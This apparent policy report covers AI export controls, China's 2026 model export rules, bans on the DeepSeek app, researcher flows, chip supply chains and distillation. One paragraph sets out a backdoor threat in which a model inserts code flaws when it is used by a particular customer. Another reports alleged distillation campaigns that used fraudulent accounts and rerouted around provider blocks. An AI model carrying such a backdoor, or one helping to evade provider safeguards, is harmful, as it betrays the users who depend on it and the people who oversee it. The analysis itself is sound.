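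Anthropic's rules exclude China and a few other countries. The June order excluded everyone except Americans, so it affected allies most, since they had been free to use the model until then. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not carry out the order as written.

### Chosen institutions for the strongest models

Anthropic shares its least restricted models by invitation. In April 2026 it gave a preview of Mythos to a small group of industry partners under Project Glasswing. The programme is meant to let organisations that run important software find and repair its flaws before attackers with similar tools discover them. Anthropic later announced an extension to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

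The programme does cross borders, but the June order showed how much a foreign partner's access depends on Washington. The exemption of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to American organisations only. Four days later, when the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining partners at home and abroad. An update the next day said that access to both models had been restored, but did not mention the foreign partners. A power company in, say, Denmark could thus have gone two weeks or more without a tool for finding weaknesses in its systems, while American ones had it again.

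OpenAI also staged a release that month. On 26 June it previewed its GPT-5.6 models to the government and, at the government's request, gave them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The German broadcaster DW also reported the request. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks. The government did not impose a licence requirement, so there was no legal order to challenge. A government has less need of export law if it can get a developer to delay a release by asking, at least while developers believe that an order might follow a refusal.

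Both companies give access first to institutions they can identify, which suits a nervous government much better than a public launch. This approach also gives officials a say in which foreign institutions get the strongest tools first, even where no rule mentions nationality.

### How well do the limits hold?

Most of what outsiders know about evasion comes from the AI companies, which can report only the cases they notice. In 2025 Anthropic admitted that companies from restricted regions were still getting access, which is good evidence that a determined business can get around a list of countries. Nobody has published an estimate of how many such customers there are, or how many the ownership rule has removed since.

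The companies enforce their rules mainly by closing accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* warns that the company may block or suspend anyone who uses its services in an unsupported place or offers them to others there. Losing an account can seriously harm a firm that has built a product on the model, but matters little to someone who can do without it. To enforce an ownership rule, a company must also find out who owns its customers, which is slow in many countries because of their corporate registers.

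The limits are probably best at stopping ordinary use. A hospital in Chengdu or a software company in Moscow is unlikely to rely on a service for its daily work if it could lose access without warning, even if it could get in. The limits can therefore push most customers in a country towards other models without stopping the few rivals or intelligence services that worry Washington most. Individual vetting is more reliable, because a developer can investigate 150 organisations far more thoroughly than hundreds of millions of users, but it also excludes the many harmless foreigners whom nobody has had time to vet.

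## Who may use Chinese models?

Chinese developers let people in most countries use their hosted models, and the Chinese government has so far not restricted this. In October 2026 it proposed requiring licences for some transfers of the underlying technology, including the weights of the strongest models. Other governments have set limits, mostly by keeping the DeepSeek app off official devices or by enforcing privacy law against it.

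### From closed-door talks to a draft

Chinese officials started discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models in June 2026, the same month the US government put Anthropic's newest models under export controls. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The commerce ministry led the talks and consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Reuters reported in July that the restrictions under discussion might cover models the companies had not yet released, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

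Officials also worried about training data leaving the country and about Western companies buying China's best start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. They may have had Manus in mind, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. China's state planning commission prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. 荣 (2026) argues in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that this case did much to bring about the October proposal.

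### Announcement No. 48

The commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October. Its first part is a draft addition to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026). The public had until 15 November to comment.

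The second part took effect immediately. Until the revised list comes into force, a company must register with the ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies. The requirement applies if the company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes into foreign ownership or control, as Manus would have done. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, then report who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. The requirement also covers exports already under way on 16 October.

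The exports that the draft would ban outright include models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, government or critical infrastructure. Models trained on "important data", the next category down, would need a licence whatever their size. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the list also includes ways of designing AI chips with stacked components.

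For most developers, the important entry is the one on the core technology of large models. It applies to a model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the second test by a wide margin. It probably also met the third when it came out, since Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. 荣 notes that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 counts it among the world's top ten, which would be enough to meet the third test.

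The third test is by far the vaguest. A developer can count parameters and estimate computing power before training starts, but its place in a ranking depends on which ranking officials use and on what its rivals release. On Epoch AI's index in September, DeepSeek and Meta shared the seventh-best score if each company counts once. If every model counts separately, a few extra entries from Anthropic and OpenAI could push DeepSeek out of the top ten. A Chinese model might even fall outside the controls because an American company had released a better one.

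The first test uses the same number as the Biden administration's control on closed model weights. The US government never enforced that control and formally removed it a month after China proposed one of its own.

### Why an answer is not an export but a copy is

China's commerce ministry applies its export controls when restricted technology moves from China to another country. By this reasoning, someone in Nairobi who asks a Chinese model a question receives only an answer, not the technology that produced it. A ministry spokesperson therefore says in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the controls don't cover apps, websites, APIs or online business software, even when they use a restricted model. The controls do cover installing that model on computers abroad, because that moves the technology out of China.

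The next table shows how the draft would treat a restricted model whose weights nobody has published yet.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign customers through an app or API | No licence |
| Puts a light version on customers' own devices | No licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Licence, automatic |
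| Installs the model on a foreign bank's servers | Licence |
| Sells the technology to a foreign company | Licence |

The second and third rows need some care. A "light version" on a phone gives a foreign user a copy of the model file, and the spokesperson did not explain how small a light version has to be. A Chinese company that wants to give customers in Brazil fast responses will probably want servers nearby. Those customers would need no permission to ask questions, but the company would need a licence to put the weights on the servers. It could get one automatically because it would still control the machines.

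The automatic licence is meant to let a company proceed almost as soon as it files the paperwork. It covers open-source releases, company-run computing centres, work on international standards, and joint research that uses foreign resources. Technology already made public through an open-source release or an academic paper needs no licence.

These two provisions apply at different times. Posting a new model is an export, so Moonshot needs the automatic licence to do it. Once the weights are public, a bank in Jakarta can install them without Beijing's approval. K3's weights are already public, because Moonshot published them in the summer. The exemption should not cover what Moonshot has kept private, such as unpublished training methods. If its engineers taught those methods to a foreign partner, they could well need a licence, even though anyone can download the resulting model. ERNIE 5.0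 has never been public, so Baidu could not use the exemption for it.

China's approach to hosted models is the opposite of the US Commerce Department's in June, when it treated every foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export. Rivals can use distillation to copy part of a hosted model's ability, but Chinese developers are behind the American leaders and have more to gain from foreign customers than to lose from foreign copying. If the Chinese government required licences for their apps, it would mostly hurt its own companies.

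The announcement names no target country, and the spokesperson said it was not aimed at any. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, contrasts this in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* with American rules that treat buyers differently by country. The account was likely to favour the Chinese approach, but the contrast is mostly fair. The draft sorts exports by what the exporter does with the technology, with one exception: members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, would get easier terms for shared technology and training. Exporters also have to name the destination, so officials will have the information they need to treat countries differently later.

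### The first registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week of the announcement. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) credits the news to a post by Yuyuan Tantian and describes it as state approval. "Approval" may be too strong, because the announcement requires companies to register but not to wait for permission. The difference may matter little to companies, since they have to file their plans with the ministry drafting the controls.

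财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers both open release and licensing abroad for some recent and forthcoming models. MiniMax posted the weights of M3.1 Flash on 23 October, just as the registrations became public. Moonshot released the weights of its strongest model in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The registration requirement therefore did not stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, including those of a model that had ranked second in the world on one index two weeks earlier.

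Although the comment period ended on 15 November, exporters must still register until the revised list takes effect. MiniMax has yet to publish the weights of M4, which is well over the 2-trillion-parameter limit. Unless the October registration already covers M4, MiniMax would have to register again before publishing them.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes Yuyuan Tantian's assurance that AI companies can keep selling "as usual". Some companies seem to welcome the change. The founder of a start-up that sells to businesses abroad told Cailian Press (财联社) that smaller firms had previously guessed at the rules and held back to be safe. Two lawyers who joined discussions of the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had adopted many of the companies' suggestions, and that they were now waiting for clearer operating instructions.

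This is much milder than the summer's talk of keeping the best models at home, but it gives the government a new power. Every release of a leading model's weights would need a licence, and officials who grant that licence automatically today could start to examine each application. They could then block a new release by refusing the licence, without having to recall anything from foreign users.

### Bans on the DeepSeek app

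Governments outside China began restricting Chinese models in January 2025, within days of DeepSeek's app becoming popular worldwide. They acted on different legal grounds, which determine how far each ban goes.

| Authority | Date | Measure | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Privacy |
| Taiwan | January 2025 | Barred government bodies from using DeepSeek | Security |
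| Texas | January 2025 | Barred the app from state-issued devices | Security |
| Australia | February 2025 | Ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems | Security |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Suspended new downloads of the app for about two months | Privacy |
| Berlin | June 2025 | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Privacy |
| United States | December 2025 | Required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems | Procurement |

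The privacy cases concern where users' data goes. Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it kept it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Berlin's commissioner objected that DeepSeek sent Germans' data to China without the safeguards European law requires, and left Apple and Google to decide whether to remove the app from their German stores.

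A company can fix a privacy problem if it is willing to change. South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent what users typed to a company affiliated with ByteDance without the users' consent. DeepSeek stopped doing this and revised its privacy policy, and its Chinese ownership did not prevent the app from returning to South Korean app stores in April 2025.

A security ban is harder to lift because it usually rests on who controls the company. Australia's home affairs department judged that DeepSeek posed an unacceptable risk to government, partly because a foreign government could order the company to hand over data. DeepSeek cannot fix that with a better privacy policy. But governments mostly apply these bans to their own staff, so an Australian official who could not use DeepSeek at work could still use it at home on a personal phone.

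Procurement rules affect private companies through government contracts. The American defence law of December 2025 also limits contractors' use of DeepSeek's AI in their work for the Pentagon, but it doesn't ban the general public from using it. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, would apply similar limits across all federal agencies and cover AI from any company controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

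Nearly all these measures name DeepSeek, singling it out as much for its fame as for its nationality. Someone in an office that bans it could often switch to Kimi or Qwen without breaking the rule, although the same worry about Chinese law applies to those models.

### Could the United States ban Chinese weights?

Chinese open-weight models raise a different problem, because a copy running on an American server sends nothing to China. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that K3's release in July started an argument in Silicon Valley about whether to ban such models altogether, as their growing use abroad worried Washington.

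The best security argument for a ban is that a developer might have trained hidden behaviour into the weights. A model could write sound code for most people but insert a flaw when the input points to a particular customer, and nobody yet knows how to rule that out by inspecting trillions of numbers. The commercial argument is that free Chinese models take customers from American companies that have to recover the cost of training. Whether that is a good reason for a ban depends on whose interests one considers, since Cognition, which built its coding model on one of Moonshot's, would have to start again from another base.

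An opponent of a ban can point out that downloaded weights are in some ways safer than the app, since the user controls the data and can test the model offline for as long as necessary. The rest of the world would also keep using the models, so only American companies would pay more, at least until domestic open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo were as good.

The Commerce Department might restrict Chinese models under a 2019 executive order that lets it prohibit dealings in technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary. In June 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. But the order rests on a statute that does not let the president restrict imports of "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Moonshot's American users could argue that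 a model file anyone may read and copy for free is informational material too. A new act of Congress would avoid the statutory problem but would probably still face a free-speech challenge.

The Kaspersky ban also shows how weights differ from ordinary software. Commerce barred both sales and updates but did not penalise people who kept the program. Penalties were hardly necessary, because antivirus software is of little use without updates for new viruses. A copy of K3, by contrast, will work as well in 2030 as it did on the day of the download, though better models will have made it less attractive by then.

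A ban could still restrict much of the model's distribution and use. Hugging Face, the American company whose website hosts Moonshot's weights, would have to take them down. Cloud companies would have to stop selling access to the model, and businesses could no longer build it into products they sell openly. Future versions would be harder to get.

How much this matters depends largely on the size of the model. At half a byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights takes

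1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 10 chips.

Few people own ten H200s, so most users of K3 rent computing power or buy hosted access from companies that a government can find. A small model can run on a laptop without any such company, so a ban on using it at home would be almost impossible to enforce.

Officials would also struggle to recognise altered versions of banned models. A start-up can train a Chinese model further, rename it and offer it through an API that shows customers only the model's answers. The government would have to demand the training records or inspect the weights. It would also need to decide how much retraining makes a Chinese model American, which it could not determine from where the companies are headquartered.

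### Foreign models inside China

Since August 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has required companies, including foreign ones, to pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice this includes any general chatbot. If a service abroad reaches people in China without following the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

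The assessment tests what the model produces. Under guidance from February 2024, a developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, from political content to discrimination and privacy. People check the answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The developer must also show that the model refuses nearly all of a set of forbidden questions without refusing many harmless ones.

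The written rules do not limit registration to Chinese companies. But in November 2024 a senior official at the regulator told the *Financial Times* that foreign companies would face a long and difficult process unless they worked with a Chinese partner. The best-known foreign companies have found partners. Samsung's Galaxy S24 phones used Google's Gemini in most countries and Baidu's ERNIE in China. Apple, which offers ChatGPT on its phones elsewhere, chose Alibaba for China.

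A foreign developer cannot easily get around this by releasing open weights. Under the 2024 guidance, companies that build a public service on somebody else's model were to use one that is already registered. A Chinese start-up that built its chatbot on an unregistered model from Meta would not have met that condition, even if it ran the model on computers in Shanghai.

The 2023 rules apply only to services for the public, so they do not stop a Chinese laboratory from studying a foreign model or a factory from using one internally. This makes it easier to use foreign open-weight models than hosted ones, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their APIs in China. ChatGPT could be offered to the Chinese public only if Beijing registered it and OpenAI added China to its list of supported countries.

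## Which people, money, parts and model outputs cross borders?

American and Chinese developers both build their models with foreign help. American companies employ many researchers educated in China and raise money from Gulf states. Chinese companies use American chips and, according to US agencies, train on answers copied from American models. Some cross-border flows are shrinking. A smaller share of China's AI researchers now leaves the country, and US law bars American venture funds from most new deals with leading Chinese developers. Gulf investment in American developers and the use of Chinese methods in American software are both growing.

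### Where researchers train and work

More of the world's top AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang found this in Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* by tracing researchers whose papers NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. They used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. That country was China for 57% of the researchers (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*) and the United States for 13% (凤凰网, 2026, *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作*).

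The table also includes 2019 figures from a smaller sample of 675 authors, which *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes.

| NeurIPS authors | Working in the United States | Working in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | 46% | 27% |
| 2025 | 34% | 41% |

Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who builds frontier models. Ma and Yang could trace the full careers of only about 40% of the 25,677 authors, using career histories the authors entered themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little of their research, so the count probably misses many of their staff. This may partly explain why Google, the top employer in 2022, has fallen behind Peking and Tsinghua universities.

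Nearly all of the top researchers working in China took their first degree there. In 2025, 57% of the traced authors had a Chinese first degree, and 69% of that group worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. Authors who took their first degree in China and worked there therefore made up about 39% of the total (0.57 × 0.69). Since 41% of all traced authors worked in China, only a few percent of the researchers there can have taken their first degree elsewhere.

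The American workforce is much more mixed. In 2022, 38% of top researchers at US organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Stan reports that the share has since risen by four percentage points, which would make it about 42%.

China can keep a larger share of its graduates while American employers also rely on them more, because there are now so many of them. In 2022, 46% of top authors were educated in China and 43% of those worked abroad, so Chinese-educated researchers working abroad made up about 20% of all top authors. In 2025, the figures were 57% and 31%, which put their share at about 18%. But NeurIPS accepted about twice as many papers in 2025, so the number of these researchers working abroad has probably grown.

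American developers vary in how much they depend on researchers from China. 凤凰网 cites a leaked list, according to which half the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. It also cites an analysis by *The Economist*, which found that 15% of the contributors to GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. These figures measure different things, since someone born in China may have studied only in America.

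### Who goes home, and who can move

Most Chinese researchers who were established in the United States have stayed. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and worked at American institutions. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. Even a small return flow can matter a great deal, since one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who returned after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot.

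A study of DeepSeek seems to give the opposite result, but it can't show how likely a Chinese researcher in America is to leave. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Because everyone in the sample had worked on a Chinese company's papers, it was bound to include many who had returned.

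DeepSeek relied little on American training for its researchers. Seven DeepSeek papers have 271 authors whose affiliations are known, and 145 of them had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers belonged to that group, so foreign experience may be more common at the core of the team. The 80 authors with some American affiliation were the most cited.

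The American and Chinese governments have both made it harder for researchers to move. Stan reports that the Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A presidential order from 2020 still bars some Chinese graduate students, and Ma wants it repealed. In June 2026 the order on Fable 5 briefly barred even Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's newest models. Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers in early 2025 to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing they would reveal secrets or be detained.

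China is also trying to recruit foreign researchers with a visa for scientists and generous research grants, but has had little success so far. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

### Who owns the developers

Foreign governments own parts of several leading American developers. MGX, an investment company backed by the state of Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI and xAI in 2024 and joined Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Singapore's sovereign fund, GIC, co-led that round. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in both Anthropic and xAI, and Humain, a Saudi state company, put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. MGX owns shares in three competing American companies, so it profits whichever of them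 wins, and its interests aren't tied to one company or country.

Anthropic's view of Gulf investment has changed. In 2024 it refused to let Saudi investors buy the stake that the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling, although a company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund bought much of it. In a memo to staff in July 2025, Amodei acknowledged that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without it. This position is in tension with his warnings about authoritarian states. The usual defence is that a shareholder without votes or a board seat can't direct the company or see its model weights.

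US law makes a similar distinction. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review a foreign purchase if it brings control, a board seat or access to sensitive technology, but small passive stakes mostly fall outside its powers. Developers can therefore take very large sums from abroad as long as the investor gets none of these.

American investment in China faces a stricter rule. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has, among other restrictions, prohibited Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. MiniMax's M4 would be at four times that limit if its training used the 4 × 10²⁵ operations assumed earlier. But the rule exempts shares traded on a stock exchange, and MiniMax and Zhipu both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. An American fund could therefore buy MiniMax shares on the market but could not negotiate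 a private investment in a similar unlisted company. The rule mainly stops investors who would bring advice and contacts as well as money.

Chinese developers have other foreign backers. Prosperity7, which belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco, invested in Zhipu in 2024. ByteDance has said global investors own about 60% of the company, and several of the largest are American firms that invested years before the rule. Selling a Chinese company outright to foreigners has become much harder. Beijing blocked the sale of Manus to Meta, for example.

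### How an AI chip is made

Engineers in California design Nvidia's H200 chip with software from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia has no factories, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon and prints the finest layers with machines from ASML, a Dutch company.

In ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, a laser turns droplets of molten tin into a plasma that gives off the light. German-made mirrors direct the light onto a patterned plate and then project a smaller image of the pattern onto the silicon. No other company sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China.

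The chip also needs very fast memory. Much of it comes from SK Hynix in South Korea, which makes it by stacking memory chips. TSMC mounts six of these stacks beside the processor. Another manufacturer then builds the finished part into a server and ships it, perhaps to a data centre in Malaysia, where the customer may be a company from yet another country.

An "American" chip passes through so many countries that several governments could stop it. The United States has the most power over the supply chain because its rules cover chips made abroad with American technology, but it couldn't quickly replace the Dutch or Taiwanese steps. In October 2025, TSMC's Arizona factory produced its first wafer (a disc of chips) for Nvidia's Blackwell series, but TSMC still planned to package those chips in Taiwan.

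Chinese chips have foreign inputs too. When the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C in 2025, it found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei has since designed its own memory for the Ascend 950 series, which MiniMax uses to run its M4 model. Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, still relies on older ASML machines.

People can carry some of this technology across a border even when the machines can't cross it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. If the team succeeds, China will depend less on foreign parts, and both governments are pushing in that direction.

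### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a foreign model's abilities without having its weights. The developer collects questions on a subject, sends them to a stronger "teacher" model and saves the answers. It discards the bad ones, such as code that fails when run, then trains its own "student" model to produce the remaining answers.

The student reads a question together with the start of the teacher's answer, and predicts the next token. Training reduces the error

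loss = −Σ ln *q*(*yₜ*),

where *yₜ* is the token the teacher actually wrote at position *t* and *q* is the probability the student gave it. If the student gave that token a 10% chance, it adds 2.3 to the loss. If further training raises the chance to 80%, it adds only 0.22. Repeated over many answers, this makes the student more likely to write and reason as the teacher does.

A developer learns more from distilling its own model than an outsider does. Its engineers can see the probability the model gave to every possible next token, while an outsider usually gets only the text. Providers also tend to hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An outsider can ask the model to explain its answer afterwards, but the explanation may leave out false starts or differ from what the model did.

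Even a few thousand answers from one model can be useful for training another. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

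Distillation can't copy a whole model. The student learns mostly about the kinds of questions its developer thought to ask, and it can also pick up the teacher's mistakes. It must already be a capable model, and training one takes a lot of computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

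### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The table lists the main allegations as described in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

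| Company | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extracted reasoning and training data and tried to manipulate Claude Code |
| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
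| Zhipu | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies say that the companies opened accounts under false pretences and sent questions through resellers that hid the questions' origin. When a provider blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. The agencies also say that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a much weaker claim than saying that it directed them.

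Anthropic had given its own figures in February. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens of answer (an assumed figure), the total would be

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens.

That is 0.03% of the 100 trillion tokens assumed earlier for MiniMax's training text. Even at Fable 5.2's present price, the answers would cost about $1.3 million. Copied answers on this scale can't replace the first and longest stage of training, but they could matter a lot in the later stages, when developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples. The student's developer also avoids paying for the research that made the answers good, which is the bigger saving.

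China's commerce ministry called the allegations unfounded and accused Washington of politicising a normal technical and commercial matter, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026). In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific, an American official told Reuters.

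The Chinese officials are right that distillation is standard. Anthropic itself calls it legitimate, and American developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The complaint is about permission, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to train competing models, and neither company offers its models in China. But breaking a company's terms is not automatically a crime, and Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal.

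Washington could still punish distillation. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, where distillation crosses into theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The September advisory also suggests that American providers should quietly give worse answers to customers they suspect. That might spoil the copied data, but customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and might never know.

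### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its own explanation, and neither has published evidence that would settle the question, such as a comparison of the same model trained with and without the copied answers.

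The lag of a few months fits Washington's view. A student model can't be trained on a teacher model's answers until the teacher is available, and collecting the answers and training on them takes time. But ideas from published research and departing employees also take months to spread, so a follower that never copied an answer might lag by a similar amount.

The hacking results are more revealing, but mixed. American developers train their public models to refuse help with cyberattacks, so distillers should find hacking ability hard to copy, and Kimi K3 was weak at it. But K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5, and Moonshot probably couldn't have copied much directly from Mythos, because only vetted organisations had access. Moonshot may still have learned general programming skills from other American models and built on those.

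DeepSeek's R1, which caused the first big argument about distillation in January 2025, is another hard case for Washington's view. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, cites Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*. Tunstall judged that DeepSeek's reasoning methods were advanced enough to work without distilling OpenAI's models. His judgment makes DeepSeek's account plausible, but it doesn't show where all of the company's training data came from.

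Distillation has probably shortened the Chinese lag and may have made up for some of the missing chips, but public evidence doesn't establish it as the main reason the lag is short. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of models built this way may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation. If so, the lag should grow as detection improves. It had not grown by July, when K3's gap was close to the smallest on record, although according to the advisory, at least Zhipu was still able to distill American models.

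### Published methods

American and Chinese researchers also share a great deal openly. Since 2018, they have written AI papers together more often than researchers from any other two countries, according to a study by the company alphaXiv described in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

One of the most important shared ideas came from Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing. In 2015 He Kaiming and three colleagues there published a way to train much deeper networks. Each block of layers adds its result, *F*(*x*), to its input, *x*, and passes on *x* + *F*(*x*). A block that has learned nothing useful then does little harm, because the input still gets through. Nearly all of today's language models use this idea. He Kaiming now teaches at MIT and works part-time for Google DeepMind.

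American developers have also adopted newer methods from Chinese companies. In 2024 DeepSeek published a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying a task and receiving a score. Developers had often trained a second large model to estimate how good a typical answer would be. DeepSeek instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares the scores *r*:

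advantage = (*r* − average of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If two of four answers are correct and score 1, and the others score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. The chipmaker Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle have used this method to train open-weight models.

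Some methods go from the United States to China and back. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published a training algorithm called Muon in 2024. Moonshot, a Chinese company, adapted it for much larger models and published the changes. PyTorch, a programming library that Meta created, now offers Moonshot's version as an option.

More of this traffic now runs from China to the United States, because Chinese developers publish much more about their leading models than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) complains that many American companies disclose little about their methods, and it is right on that point. An American company can read how DeepSeek trained a model and use the idea without telling anyone, so outsiders can't tell how much the best American models draw on Chinese research.

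## Whose models does the rest of the world use?

American companies' AI apps have by far the most users. But on OpenRouter, an API marketplace for programmers, Chinese models process several times as much text as American ones, and developers also download Chinese weights more often than American ones. The leader differs because apps, APIs and downloadable weights serve different customers.

| Measure | American | Chinese |
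|---|---|---|
| People using apps | ChatGPT: 1.2 billion a week; Gemini: 1 billion a month | Doubao: 172 million a month; DeepSeek: 145 million a month (both September 2025) |
| Tokens through OpenRouter, week to 22 November 2026 | 19.2 trillion | 111.2 trillion |
| Downloads of open-weight language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 723 million | 1.15 billion |

### People who open an app

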